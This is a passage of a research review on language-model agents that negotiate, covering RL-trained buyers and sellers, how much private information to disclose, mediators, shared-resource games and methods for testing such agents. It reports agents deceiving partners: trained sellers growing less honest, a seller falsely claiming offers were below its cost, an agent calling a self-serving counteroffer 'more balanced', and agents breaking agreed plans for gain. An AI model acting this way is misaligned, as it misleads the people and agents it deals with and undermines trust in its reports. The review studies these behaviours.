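Knowing the limit made almost no difference to the untrained buyer, but after training it helped by 17 or 29 percentage points. So a model can learn to exploit knowledge of a partner's limit, at least when the partner is weak and the model has practiced in exactly that situation.

The trained buyers also became less honest, by about 0.35 points on the 0–4 scale, although nothing in the reward encouraged deception. Trained sellers changed more. When the buyer was uninformed, as in their training, the sellers' honesty fell by 0.44 points with GRPO and 0.72 with CISPO. The price rose by 35% of the surplus with GRPO and 47% with CISPO. The CISPO seller pushed the average price slightly above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money on a typical deal. But the sellers' deal rate fell by 13 percentage points with GRPO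 and 28 with CISPO.

Unlike the buyers, the trained sellers got nearly the same price whether or not they knew the buyer's limit. They seem to have learned to ask for a high price and wait for the buyer to give in. This strategy worked only if they could talk to the buyer. Without messages, the CISPO seller's deal rate fell from 76% to 30% when the seller knew the buyer's limit, and from 63% to 2.5% when the buyer knew the seller's.

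The evidence about how trained buyers used messages is mixed. Without messages, the informed CISPO buyer lost its advantage, while the informed GRPO buyer's advantage stayed the same.

Some of the drop in honesty may reflect the prices sellers asked for rather than what they said. In one negotiation over salt, a trained seller opened by saying that it wanted a fair price for both parties, almost exactly as the untrained model had. But it asked for $7.00 when the buyer's limit was $6.17, and they settled on $6.50 in the next round. The judge rated the untrained seller's honesty 2 and the trained seller's 0. A judge who can see a seller's limit might treat a high asking price as a lie about that limit, even though it isn't one.

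A single model trained to play both roles split the surplus unevenly. The seller's side improved more than the buyer's, and some deals that would have helped both sides failed. In the CISPO version, when only the buyer was informed, the total gain fell from 90% to 83% of what was possible.

Bergemann and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, after a first stage of training on example negotiations, but GRPO had nearly the opposite effect. A larger seller model, with 14 billion parameters, closed 49% of possible deals with GPT-4.1 after the first stage and 99% after GRPO. Its share of the surplus ended at 40%, almost the same as before any training.

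They blame the reward, which gave the same score for the bargaining result whether an agent sensibly walked away or accepted a loss. In negotiations with o3-mini where no good deal existed, the smaller model, acting as the seller, accepted a loss 0.25% of the time after the first stage and 6.5% of the time after the second.

The training partners probably mattered too. An untrained copy of Qwen3-8B concedes easily, so an agent negotiating with it is quickly rewarded for asking for more. GPT-4.1 is a harder opponent, and an agent that asks it for too much may end up with nothing. The grocery negotiations also always had a good deal available, so those agents never needed to learn when to leave. Rewarding an agent for its own profit can therefore make it tougher or more accommodating, depending on its training partner and what happens when talks fail.

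### Why an earlier study found the opposite

Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, concluded that language models can effectively exploit private information. Two copies of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a Google model that is now very old, took turns making offers, and the seller always went first. The seller's limit was $1,000, and the buyer's varied between $1,000 and $2,900. In the main comparison, the prompts told both agents that they were busy and wanted to close the deal quickly.

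The seller got about 78% of the surplus when both agents knew both price limits and the buyer's was at least $2,000, but only about half when the buyer alone knew both. A buyer with a limit of $2,500 would pay about $2,170 in the first case and $1,750 in the second. Deng and colleagues infer that the buyer's information advantage cancelled out the seller's advantage from going first.

The buyer was informed in both conditions, so they differ only in what the seller knew. The same change had the opposite effect in the grocery experiment, where Claude Sonnet 4.6's share as a seller rose from 48% to 68% when it no longer knew the buyer's limit. The two results therefore conflict. Deng and colleagues' comparison shows that ignorance hurt the seller, but it does not show that the buyer used its knowledge well. Measuring the value of the buyer's knowledge would have required a condition in which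 equally impatient agents were both uninformed.

Their published dialogues suggest why not knowing the buyer's limit might have hurt sellers so much. Uninformed sellers did not know even a range for this limit. In these examples, a seller with a limit of $1,000 always opens at $2,000. If impatient sellers did the same, they would often have started below what the buyer could pay. With a buyer's limit of $2,900, a seller who opens at $2,000 gets only 53% of the surplus even if the buyer accepts at once. The grocery sellers, by contrast, knew the highest limit the buyer might have and usually opened near it. An agent's prior beliefs about its partner could therefore explain much of the difference between the studies.

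The instructions may also account for some of the difference. Deng and colleagues told their agents to be strategic, aggressive and completely rational, and to get the best possible price, whereas the grocery agents had no such goal. Instructions clearly affected the price in Deng and colleagues' experiment. When both agents knew both limits, the seller's share was about 63% if they were told to be patient and 78% if they were told to be impatient.

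The order of offers is a less likely cause of the disagreement. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tried alternating offers in preliminary tests and found similar results, though they don't report numbers. Self-play can't explain the disagreement, because both studies used it, but it makes both sets of results harder to generalise, since a model's success depends heavily on its opponent. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, o3 as a seller got 68% of the surplus against itself and 88% against Gemini 2.5 Flash.

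The effect depends partly on the model. Untrained Qwen3-8B didn't show the reversal, as prices favoured the seller in every condition. The effect was strong in both Claude models and uneven in Qwen3.5-9B, where uninformed sellers had a clear advantage and uninformed buyers only a slight one. There is no simple trend with capability, since GPT-5.5 showed a smaller effect than GPT-5.2 for uninformed buyers and a larger one for uninformed sellers. More capable models might still be more prone to the effect, perhaps because they make better use of the range when choosing a first offer.

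An experimenter could separate these causes by running one current model under both sets of instructions and giving the uninformed side either no information about its partner's limit, a narrow range for it, or a wide range. If the uninformed side gains only when it has a wide range, its advantage comes from the optimistic first offers that the range encourages rather than from ignorance itself. Pairing an informed model with a program that follows a fixed bargaining strategy would also show how much the informed side loses through its own offers, since the program's offers would be the same whatever the model knew.

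## How much information to disclose when interests partly conflict

An agent can have more or less access to a partner's private information. Someone who sends an agent to buy a laptop may hope to pay $500 but be willing to pay $1,000. The seller's agent could learn the second figure, or only that some price would suit both sides, or nothing. When interests partly conflict, the same fact can help two agents find a good deal and help one of them take more of it. In theory, extra information can't hurt a lone decision maker, as Blackwell showed, but it did hurt the traders in Hirshleifer's analysis. How much to disclose is also becoming a practical question now that people let agents trade for them, as in Anthropic's marketplace experiment Project Deal.

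### Three markets and three levels of disclosure

Erdogan and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.7, in three kinds of market. In most tests, copies of one model played every role, and the prompt told each copy to maximise its own gain. Each level of disclosure adds to the one before it:

| Task | Least | Coarse | Full |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
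| Trading two goods | own values | how the partner ranks the goods | the partner's exact values |
| Haggling over one item | own limit | that a price acceptable to both exists | the partner's exact limit |
| Auction with three buyers and three sellers | own limit | the order of the buyers' limits and of the sellers' limits | everyone's exact limits |

Agents sometimes propose a very good deal and then settle on a worse one, so Erdogan and colleagues score the two separately. Both scores run from 0 for no trade to 1 for the best possible outcome. Candidate quality, *Q*, is the score of the best offer either agent made that would have left neither worse off than no trade. Realised performance, *W*, is the score of the final outcome. The difference, *L* = *Q* − *W*, is the value the agents found but didn't collect. If information raises *Q* but lowers *W*, it has helped the agents find good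 deals but made it harder for them to agree on one.

In trading and in auctions, the score is joint value as a share of the maximum. In haggling, it is the rescaled Nash product from the first section, which measures how evenly the price divides the surplus:

4(*v* − *p*)(*p* − *c*)/(*v* − *c*)²

The buyer's limit is *v*, the seller's is *c*, and the price is *p*. Suppose *c* is 40 and *v* is 80. A price of 60 gives each side 20 and scores 1.00. A price of 50 gives the buyer 30 and the seller 10, and still scores 0.75. A price of 78 gives the buyer 2 and the seller 38, and scores 0.19. A low average score can come from lopsided deals or from failed negotiations, so it has to be reported with the agreement rate.

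### When a ranking is already enough

In one of the trading markets, agent A starts with three units of X and one of Y, and agent B has one X and three Y. Each X is worth 45 to A and 95 to B, while each Y is worth 55 to A and 5 to B. Two of the possible trades are:

| Trade | A's gain | B's gain | Joint value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A gives three X for three Y | 30 | 270 | 300 |
| A gives one X for three Y | 120 | 80 | 200 |

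The agents can find the first trade from rankings alone. A prefers Y and B prefers X, so every one-for-one swap helps both, and they should keep swapping until one of them has nothing left to swap. If B also discloses its exact values, A can learn that B would still gain from giving up three Y for a single X. In a market like this one, full disclosure doesn't help the agents find the highest combined value, but it lets A work out how much it can demand from B.

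Several models used exact values in just this way, but others benefited from them. The table gives joint value as a percentage of the maximum, averaged over 90 markets:

| Model | Coarse | Full |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7 | 90.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2 | 88.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1 | 85.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9 | 79.0 |

Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 also did worse with exact values, and Grok 4.3 did better. In the table, the two models that did worse were already getting almost all of the possible value, while the two that did better were still missing more than a quarter of it.

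Erdogan and colleagues call a counteroffer extractive if it raises the proposer's gain but lowers both the partner's gain and the total, compared with the offer it replaces. In markets where B had more room to make such counteroffers, full disclosure raised their average number per negotiation from 0.63 to 1.50 for GPT-6 Sol and from 0.63 to 1.13 for Claude Opus 5.5. With GPT-6 Sol, B's gain rose by 11.1% of the maximum joint value, while A's fell by 22.5%.

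Extractive counteroffers don't always reduce joint value, because the partner can refuse them. GPT-6 Luna made more of them under full disclosure in every group of markets, and joint value still rose. In one negotiation, a GPT-5.1 agent described a counteroffer as "more balanced" although it raised the agent's own share from 26.7% to 93.3%. Its partner objected, and they agreed on a more even deal.

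The prompts may have encouraged much of this behaviour. The trading agents had instructions to calculate the partner's gain from each serious option whenever they had exact values, and to seek the deal that was best for themselves among those the partner would probably accept. Equal gains were explicitly not an objective. The agents that haggled over groceries in the previous section, which did badly when they knew their partner's limit, had no such instructions. The trading results therefore show how models use exact values when instructed to seek their own advantage, which may differ from what they do by default.

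### Haggling and the last offer

In the shortest haggling games, which allowed two messages, one agent named a price and the other accepted or rejected it. The one-offer seller in the theory section follows the same rules, and GPT-5.1 behaved almost as that theory predicts. When sellers made the offer, moving from coarse to full disclosure raised their average share of the surplus from 68.8% to 97.3%. When buyers made the offer, the same change lowered the sellers' share from 27.4% to 0.4%.

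The same pattern appeared when only the seller knew both limits. When the seller made the single offer, its average gain was higher than under coarse disclosure with all ten models. When the buyer made the offer, the seller's average gain was the same or lower with nine of the ten. The comparison is imperfect because the buyer also lost the assurance that a deal was possible, but it suggests that the informed grocery hagglers benefited so little from their knowledge partly because the rules never let them make a final offer.

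With six messages, full disclosure raised the balance score for seven of the ten models. GPT-6 Sol's score rose from 0.71 to 0.83, but GPT-5.1's fell by 0.20 to 0.57, and Grok 4.7's fell from 0.71 to 0.17. Full disclosure increased the Grok 4.7 agents' agreement rate from 80% to 100%, but on much more lopsided terms. Their candidate quality rose from 0.79 to 0.97, which shows that they proposed nearly even prices at some point but didn't settle on them.

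Longer conversations led to more even deals between fully informed agents for most models. When the message limit rose from two to six, the average balance of completed deals rose from 0.24 to 0.92 for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 0.06 to 0.83 for GPT-6 Sol. Game theory doesn't predict this. All the message limits were even numbers, and the last message could only accept or reject, so the agent that spoke first also made the last offer. A partner who cares only about money should accept any gain at that point, however small. Two perfectly rational agents would anticipate this, so the first speaker would get nearly everything regardless of the message limit.

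Most models evidently settled before the last possible offer, but Grok 4.7 didn't give up the advantage. With a limit of six messages, its sellers got 98.7% of the surplus when they spoke first and 17.4% when they spoke second. GPT-5.1 was in between. It reached the last possible offer in 17 of 30 negotiations under full disclosure, compared with 5 of 30 under coarse disclosure, and in 13 of those 17 it asked for more than in its previous offer. Erdogan and colleagues describe a first-mover advantage, but with six messages the first speaker also makes the last offer. Separating the two effects would require an odd message limit, which gives the last offer to the second speaker.

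Exact limits were most useful when the surplus was small. When the surplus was 15 or less, full disclosure raised the average score in all six pairings of different models, by 8 to 78 points out of 100. When the surplus was above 35, full disclosure lowered the average score in the three pairings that included GPT-5.1, by 13 to 28 points.

A small surplus is easy to miss when neither side knows the other's limit, as one failed negotiation shows. A Claude Sonnet 5 seller could accept anything above 22.4, and a GPT-5.1 buyer could pay up to 26.6. The buyer offered 23.3, then 25, then 26. The seller claimed each time that the offer was below its cost, and turned down the last one, although any of the three would have left both better off. The bluff would have been pointless if the buyer had known the seller's limit.

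Full disclosure also prevented simpler mistakes. Across 90 negotiations at each level of information, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a loss-making price eight times with the least information, five times with coarse information and never with full information. In most of these cases, the model wrote in its explanation that the offer should be rejected. Every model ran with low reasoning effort, which may have made such slips more common.

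### Auctions where every price is final

Full disclosure did the most damage in the auctions. Each buyer submitted one bid and each seller one asking price, all at the same time and with no later revisions. The auction paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and so on while the bid was at least the asking price. Each pair traded at the midpoint of its two prices.

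| Joint value, % of maximum | Coarse | Full |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6 | 64.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9 | 91.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6 | 92.0 |

All ten models except Gemini 3.7 Flash lost value. The agents' prices nearly always matched the right buyers and sellers. If every profitable pair had traded, each model would have collected more than 99% of the possible gains at either level of disclosure. When profitable pairs failed to trade, it was because they asked each other for too much.

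Suppose a buyer with a limit of 80 faces a seller with a limit of 40, and both know both figures. If the seller asks for 70 and the buyer bids 50, they make no deal and lose a joint gain of 40. Agents that know only the rankings can't tell how far apart the limits are, so they stay closer to their own limits, and the bid is more likely to reach the asking price. Under full disclosure, sellers set prices further above their costs with every model, and buyers bid further below their limits with every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash.

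In a sealed auction, an agent can judge how far to push only if it knows what price its partner will name, and knowing the partner's limit is not enough. The same is true of Chatterjee and Samuelson's sealed-price game. With several rounds, the buyer and seller in the example could have noticed the gap and closed it.

Full disclosure did the most harm when the gains from trade were large. It reduced the number of completed trades for nine models when every worthwhile trade had a wide margin, but several models, including GPT-6 Sol, completed more trades under full disclosure when the smallest margin was narrow.

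Erdogan and colleagues also gave exact limits to only one side and announced this to everyone. In all four models tested, the informed side's share of the realised gains rose, whether that side was the buyers or the sellers. The opposite happened in the grocery experiment. The auction agents were explicitly told to maximise their payoff and could name a price only once, and either difference could explain the contrast.

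### When exact figures help the search

The trading results reversed with ten goods instead of two. Full disclosure gave better final outcomes than coarse disclosure for nine of the ten models, and outcomes for the tenth, GPT-6 Sol, hardly changed. GPT-5.1 reached 63.8% of the maximum with coarse disclosure and 80.4% with full disclosure. In the two-good markets, the agents could reach the maximum by each handing over everything they had plenty of. In the ten-good markets, that plan achieved only 43% to 72% of the maximum, because some of the transfers destroyed value. The agents had to choose which goods to include, and a ranking doesn't show how much the partner would gain or lose on each.

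The quality of the best offer rose for all ten models, so the exact values seem to have improved the search. However, the evidence comes from only six basic markets, each played twice with the goods' names swapped. Adding goods also changed how much the agents could extract from each other, which may explain part of the reversal.

Exact figures are worth disclosing when a good deal is hard to find, either because few prices would work or because there are many possible trades. When a ranking already points to the best deal, exact figures mostly help the other agent judge how much to demand.

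Conversation can partly replace information given at the start. Extending the trading talks from two messages to twelve raised GPT-5.1's joint value by 30.6 percentage points when the agents started with the least information, but by only 2.8 points when they started with all of it. Eight of the ten models showed a difference in this direction, although the test used only six markets.

Agents can also share information with only some of their partners. Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents in Supply Chain Games*, simulated a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a manufacturer, each ordering stock from the next and trying to keep its own costs down. Sharing information between just two neighbouring firms steadied orders along the chain about as much as sharing among all four. However, the reported results measure how much orders fluctuated, which doesn't show which firms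 saved money.

### Telling a mediator instead

An agent that volunteers information can end up with a much worse deal. In *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), language models bargain for a user against a program that follows fixed rules, so the researchers could add one disclosing sentence to a negotiation and measure its effect. Where both versions ended in a deal, the sentence lowered the agent's normalised surplus by about 0.3. More guarded agents, however, may reach fewer deals. One set of added instructions made a small Qwen model breach its duties to the user less often, but cut its deal rate from 59% to 26%.

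Some models withhold information even when there is no penalty for sharing it. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, told ten agents to maximise their total revenue from tasks that required facts held by others. A public directory showed who had each fact, and agents could send facts without penalty. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result. When the system automatically answered all requests for facts, o3 reached 95%, so it could do the tasks once it had the information. A small bonus for sharing helped the models that had been withholding. The models tested are older ones.

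Giving the information to a third party keeps either negotiator from using it against the other. Erdogan and colleagues tested this with four models in 30 of the two-good markets. A third copy of the model, instructed to maximise joint value, proposed one trade, which went ahead only if both agents privately accepted it. This mediator had no stake in the division, and with exact values it came close to the maximum joint value. When the self-interested agents negotiated directly in the same markets, they did better with rankings than with exact values.

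When the mediator had only rankings or less information, it did worse than direct negotiation. An ideal mediator would never do worse, since it could pass the two sides' messages along. Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz make this point in *The Value of Mediation in Long Cheap Talk* (2023) about conversations between an informed sender and a receiver who has to act. They also prove that a mediator adds nothing when the receiver has only two possible actions, but can benefit both sides in some games with more actions. The language-model mediator was far from this ideal because it couldn't ask the agents anything before making its one proposal.

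In Yang and Nyarko's experiment with people selling a web domain, the mediator asked questions only after the two sides had agreed on a price. This timing gives people a reason to be open. A buyer with a product launch coming up will hide the deadline while they are still negotiating the price, because the seller could hold out for more. Once they have agreed on the price, the buyer can safely mention the deadline, and the seller may want a quick sale too. The seller could still demand something in return for speed, but can't reopen the price without the buyer's consent.

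As support, Yang and Nyarko cite an experiment by Onderstal and Yang on suppliers who knew which project location a buyer would value most. Only 42% of suppliers recommended that location if asked before the auction for the contract, when doing so could drive down the price, but 94% of winners recommended it if asked afterward. But waiting to disclose until there is a deal isn't enough by itself. In a 2016 study by Gettinger and colleagues, pairs could use negotiation software to improve an inefficient deal, but they had to reopen talks with each other. Only 21 of 163 pairs ended up with a better deal.

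### Sharing a pool of resources

*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) varied what agents knew, as Erdogan and colleagues did, and also how far the agents' goals conflicted. Two agents buy materials from a shared pool of 10 wood, 10 stone and 6 gold. Each has $18 to spend on at most two materials, and has three private projects that turn materials into points. After up to five messages each, they submit their purchases at the same time. If their combined orders for any material exceed what the pool holds (an overdraw), neither scores anything. A game lasts four rounds, and each agent is told to maximise its own total.

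The compatibility ratio measures how much two agents' interests conflict. It is the highest joint score they can reach, divided by the sum of the scores each could get with the whole pool to itself. At a ratio of 1.0, both agents can get their best result at once.

In one scenario, the first agent earns 9 points for every 3 stone, and the second earns 9 points for 3 stone and 1 wood. Either could score 27 points alone, for a sum of 54, but their highest possible combined score is 29, which is 0.54 of that sum. To reach 29, one agent must take nine of the ten stone and score 27, while the other scores 2 from minor projects that use gold.

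Yao and colleagues kept only scenarios that every model they were studying had solved on its own in a single attempt, with full information about both sides. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash. When copies of the same model played each other, the results were:

| Compatibility ratio | Overdraws, no talk | Overdraws, with talk | Joint score, no talk | Joint score, with talk |
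| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 78% | 31% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.8 | 67% | 19% | 29% | 75% |
| 1.0 | 39% | 9% | 57% | 87% |

The joint scores are percentages of the best possible total. Talking helped a great deal at every level, even when the goals were fully compatible. Silent agents still overdrew in 39% of those rounds, because several plans can be equally good and the two agents may pick ones that clash, like the friends with two cafés.

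Even when they could talk, the agents reached the best joint total in only 33% of rounds at a ratio of 0.5 and 70% at 1.0. The lower figure is hard to interpret because a selfish agent that refuses the "optimal" plan may be bargaining sensibly. In the stone scenario, the agents could also split the work so that one scores 18 and the other 9. This counts as a miss because it is 2 points short of the best total, but it is far more acceptable to the agent that would otherwise get 2. The agents could also take turns getting the stone, but the higher scorer alternated through all four rounds in just 2.2% of games with unchanging projects. At a ratio of 1.0, agents have no selfish reason to refuse the best plan, so the 30% of rounds that missed the best total are better evidence of poor coordination.

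### What remained after the agents knew everything

Yao and colleagues then put both agents' project details into both prompts. They ran 120 games between Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, and compared them with the same pairing's ordinary games:

| Percentage | Private projects | Visible projects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rounds with an overdraw | 12.3 | 8.1 |
| Joint score, out of the best possible | 79.6 | 85.3 |
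| Rounds that reached the best total | 52.9 | 50.0 |
| Rounds with a wasteful equal split | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| Poor but workable allocations repeated unchanged | 23.1 | 46.7 |
| Rounds with incompatible views of the task | 37.5 | 1.0 |
| Rounds with a broken commitment | 14.8 | 13.8 |

A judge model produced the last two rows and agreed only moderately well with a human annotator, but the pattern is still informative. Access almost eliminated misunderstandings about what each side needed. It also removed most of the equal splits that agents seem to fall back on when they don't know who needs what. But the agents did not reach the best total more often, and they became more likely to stick with a mediocre plan.

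Yao and colleagues conclude that the remaining difficulty lies in the interaction, specifically in forming a joint plan, keeping to it and carrying it out. *Mind or Message?* suggests the same. Its negotiators lost almost as much when they were honest, and only 0.7% of their deals were Pareto-efficient.

In one round of the ordinary games, a plan failed after both sides had accepted it. An agent proposed taking 2 stone and 8 wood and leaving its partner 8 stone and 2 wood. The partner agreed and bought exactly that. The first agent then recalculated its purchase in private reasoning that never mentioned the agreement. It noticed that 10 wood would let it run its best project twice, and ordered all 10. The two orders totaled 12 wood, so both agents scored zero.

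Yao and colleagues call this "proposer amnesia". In other rounds, an agent broke its word after it noticed a more rewarding option, which looks more like opportunism than forgetting. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully separated the two behaviors. The distinction matters because a written reminder of the agreement might help a forgetful agent but wouldn't stop an opportunistic one.

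The agents in the main test may also have lacked some relevant information. In a further 12 games, Yao and colleagues showed each agent the other's reward function as well, and the pair reached the best total in 64.6% of rounds, the highest rate they observed. They suggest that agents need to know their partner's incentives as well as its resource needs. If so, the main test understates how much access to a partner's information can help, but 12 games are too few to confirm this.

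Prompts meant to improve the conversation had mixed results. In 20 games between Qwen 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a ratio of 0.5, an instruction to begin each round by sharing project details cut overdraws from 28.7% to 17.5% and raised the rate of best totals from 20.7% to 28.8%. An instruction to reason about the partner's goals lowered that rate to 16.3%. Yao and colleagues think the second prompt distracted agents from carrying out their own plans, and a similar prompt seemed to hurt the small model that Hua and colleagues tested. But the drop from 20.7% to 16.3% amounts to three or four rounds out of 80, which could easily be chance.

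A stricter test of their explanation would bind the agents to any split they both accept. If the agents then stopped overdrawing but still rarely reached the best totals, their main problem would be choosing a plan rather than keeping to it.

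## How to test a language agent that negotiates

To measure how much an agent gains from knowing its partner's limit, an experimenter needs to compare the agent's results with and without that knowledge. This is easy to get wrong, because a language model can learn the limit from its own prompt or from a partner that reveals it.

### How information leaks into a test

Information leaks most obviously in the single-author simulation, where the model that writes Donovan's lines is also given Benjamin's list of friends. It can also leak between separate agents if a script fills in their prompts from a shared template. In the prompts that Zhou and colleagues published in 2024, the private-goal and mutual-access versions differ only in one field, the partner's goal. A script that filled in this field by mistake would turn the private-goal condition into the mutual-access one, and the dialogues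 might still look normal.

Even with correct prompts, the partner may reveal its private information. In the supply-contract negotiations of *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, each buyer had one of two private types. Buyers truthfully revealed their type, directly or by implication, in about half of their messages, and posed as the other type in fewer than 5%. A seller who isn't told the buyer's type may therefore soon learn it. If informed and uninformed sellers then do equally well, the experimenter could wrongly conclude that knowing the type doesn't help, even though both sellers knew it.

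Simulated users also tend to volunteer more information than people do. Many tests of customer-service agents use a language model as the customer and give it a full description of the task. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customers in one such test, τ-bench, with 451 people, keeping the same 165 airline and retail tasks and the same agent, GPT-5.2. Simulated customers often gave a full name, email address and order number at once, where a person might say only that they needed help with a return. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Volunteered information probably explains only part of this gap, because the simulated customers were also more polite and complained less.

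Customer and agent mostly want the same thing in these tasks, but in haggling, a simulated buyer that volunteered its budget would make a mediocre seller look skilled. A better prompt may not make simulated buyers more realistic. In a small trial with 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues used their findings to write a prompt for GPT-5-mini intended to make the simulated customer more realistic. Some features moved closer to human behaviour, but the overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

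### Reporting who knew what

The "simulation card" that Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2024 is a short form for describing a simulation, based on the "model cards" that developers use to document trained models. It asks:

- whether one model or several produced the dialogue, and what information asymmetry there was between the agents;
- whether the agents were prompted, fine-tuned or rule-based, and whether people took part;
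- which platform and subject area the simulation used, and any special features such as memory;
- what the simulation is for, and how the researchers measured realism, success and safety;
- what ethical concerns and other cautions apply.

They also ask researchers to justify how much each agent could see and to test more than one level of access.

It's unclear how many researchers have adopted the card, but several later studies report the same information in their own formats. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a simulated market from Microsoft, lists the information behind each buying strategy it compares. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) specifies which facts are public and which are private in AgenticPay, its test of negotiating agents. *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026), a collection of 22 games for language models, makes each message either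 public, visible to one team, or private to one agent. Hidden information is central to all three designs, so they are poor evidence of how well other researchers report it.

For bargaining, the card's single entry on information asymmetry isn't detailed enough, because readers also need to know whether each agent was aware of what its partner knew, and what range of limits an uninformed agent considered possible. The rules and instructions matter just as much. In Erdogan and colleagues' shortest games, when both sides were fully informed, nearly the whole surplus went to whichever side had the right to make the only offer. A report that listed only "both sides informed" would leave out the main cause of that result.

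### A test in five steps

Suppose an experimenter wants to know what agent A gains from access to the private information of its partner, B.

1. **Write scenarios with known payoffs.** Draw each side's limit or priorities at random, and include some scenarios in which no deal would suit both sides.
2. **Run every scenario under four conditions:** neither side informed, only A, only B, and both. Keep the models, instructions, order of offers and payoffs the same. Telling B that A is informed changes the game, so test that separately.
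3. **Measure A's beliefs.** Before each offer, ask A in private for its estimate of B's limit or priorities, and compare the answer with the truth. Run some negotiations without these questions, because answering them may change how A bargains.
4. **Measure how A uses its beliefs.** Compare each offer with the best offer A could have made if its stated belief were true.
5. **Measure the outcome.** Record A's gain, B's gain and the joint value, and count a failed negotiation as zero gain for both.

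The value of the information to A is then:

*V* = A's average gain with access − A's average gain without access,

for the same scenarios and the same partner.

For example, suppose seller A has a limit of $40 and makes one final offer to a buyer with a limit of $80. Without access to the buyer's limit, A guesses that it is $60, asks for $58 and gains $18. With access, A asks for $65 and gains $25, so the information is worth $7 to A. An ideal seller would ask for just under $80 and gain almost $15 more, but a test of beliefs alone would still give A a perfect score because A now knows the limit exactly. Joint value is $40 both times, so A's extra $7 comes entirely from the buyer.

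*V* can also be negative, as it was for the informed models that bargained over groceries. Replacing B with a fixed program would show how much of the loss comes from A's own offers.

Moderate effects can be missed in small samples. If A's share of the surplus has a standard deviation of 0.3, the difference between two independent averages of 100 negotiations each has a standard error of about 0.04, so the experimenter could easily miss an effect smaller than 0.08. Using the same limits in every condition reduces this noise, but some remains because models give different answers to the same prompt.

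### What a deal rate leaves out

Suppose an agent closes 94% of its negotiations, the rate in the 2024 single-author haggling dialogues, but gets only 10% of the surplus in each deal. It gains an average of 0.94 × 0.10 = 0.094 of the available surplus. An agent that closes 60% but gets half of the surplus averages 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30, more than three times as much. Joint value reverses the ranking, because the first agent's negotiations produce 94% of the possible surplus and the second's only 60%. Someone choosing an agent to represent them should prefer the second, while a marketplace operator might prefer the first.

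AgenticPay shows how much value agents can lose even when they nearly always reach a deal. Its 160 tasks cover online shopping, food delivery, taxi rides and apartment rentals, with one or more buyers, sellers and products. The agents negotiate over price and other terms, such as delivery time or lease length. Liu and colleagues set how much each side values each term, so they could calculate the best possible joint value.

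One study tested five models, usually with the same model on both sides. Only 0.6% to 8.2% of negotiations ran out of time, but the average deal fell 33% to 43% short of the maximum joint value. Deals that came close to the maximum were often lopsided. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close most often, in 21.2% of its deals, but only 8.5% of its deals were both close to the maximum and reasonably balanced.

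AgenticPay's main score combines agreement, value, balance and speed. If the buyer and seller gain fractions *r*<sub>b</sub> and *r*<sub>s</sub> of the maximum joint value in round *t*, the score is:

0.99<sup>*t*−1</sup> × (20 + 320 *r*<sub>b</sub>*r*<sub>s</sub>).

An even split of the maximum in the first round scores 100. A first-round deal that leaves one side with no gain scores 20, while a failed negotiation scores about −2.6. The score can therefore rise partly because agents agree more readily, although Liu and colleagues report that standard measures of joint welfare gave consistent results.

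The agents also wrote a private estimate of the partner's limit and tactics before each message. Without this step, the score of an open-weight Qwen model fell from 30.9 to 27.4 in the simpler tasks and from 23.2 to 17.5 in markets with several buyers or sellers. Writing the estimates seems to have helped, but the scores don't measure how accurate the estimates were.

### Checking a judge against people

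Some goals, such as comforting a friend, have no obvious payoff to calculate, so SOTOPIA uses GPT-4 as a judge. The paper compares GPT-4's scores with paid workers' ratings of 200 dialogues. For goal completion, the correlation with the workers' average rating was 0.71 when models played the characters and 0.78 when people did. The correlation was only 0.22 for how well models kept secrets. When GPT-4 disagreed with people, its scores were usually too high.

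A correlation doesn't detect such a bias, because a judge that added a point to every score would rank the dialogues in the same order. An equal bias also does no harm when the aim is to compare two agents. But *SOTOPIA-π* (2024) found that the judge could overrate one agent much more than another. Its researchers trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, on dialogues that GPT-4 had rated highly for goal completion. They then tested it on SOTOPIA's hard scenarios:

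| Agent | GPT-4's rating | People's rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 |
| Trained Mistral-7B | 5.71 | 4.29 |

The small model had almost caught up with GPT-4 in the judge's scores, but people rated it nearly a full point lower. Choosing training examples by the judge's score also selects for whatever the judge overrates. An agent trained this way should therefore be evaluated another way, preferably by people.

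Later studies often rely on the original validation even when they use a different judge. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* cites it to support using GPT-4o, a newer model. The paper also reports results from Claude and Llama judges, which favoured the same training method, but acknowledges that nobody had validated these judges against people within SOTOPIA. Judges can share a bias, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement with people.

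Comparisons with people can also make a model look like a better judge than it is. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) asked legal experts to rate how satisfied the parties in simulated disputes would be. Pairs of experts agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.344 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The best model had a kappa of 0.358, but it was compared with the majority of three experts, which is easier to agree with than a single expert because some individual errors cancel out.

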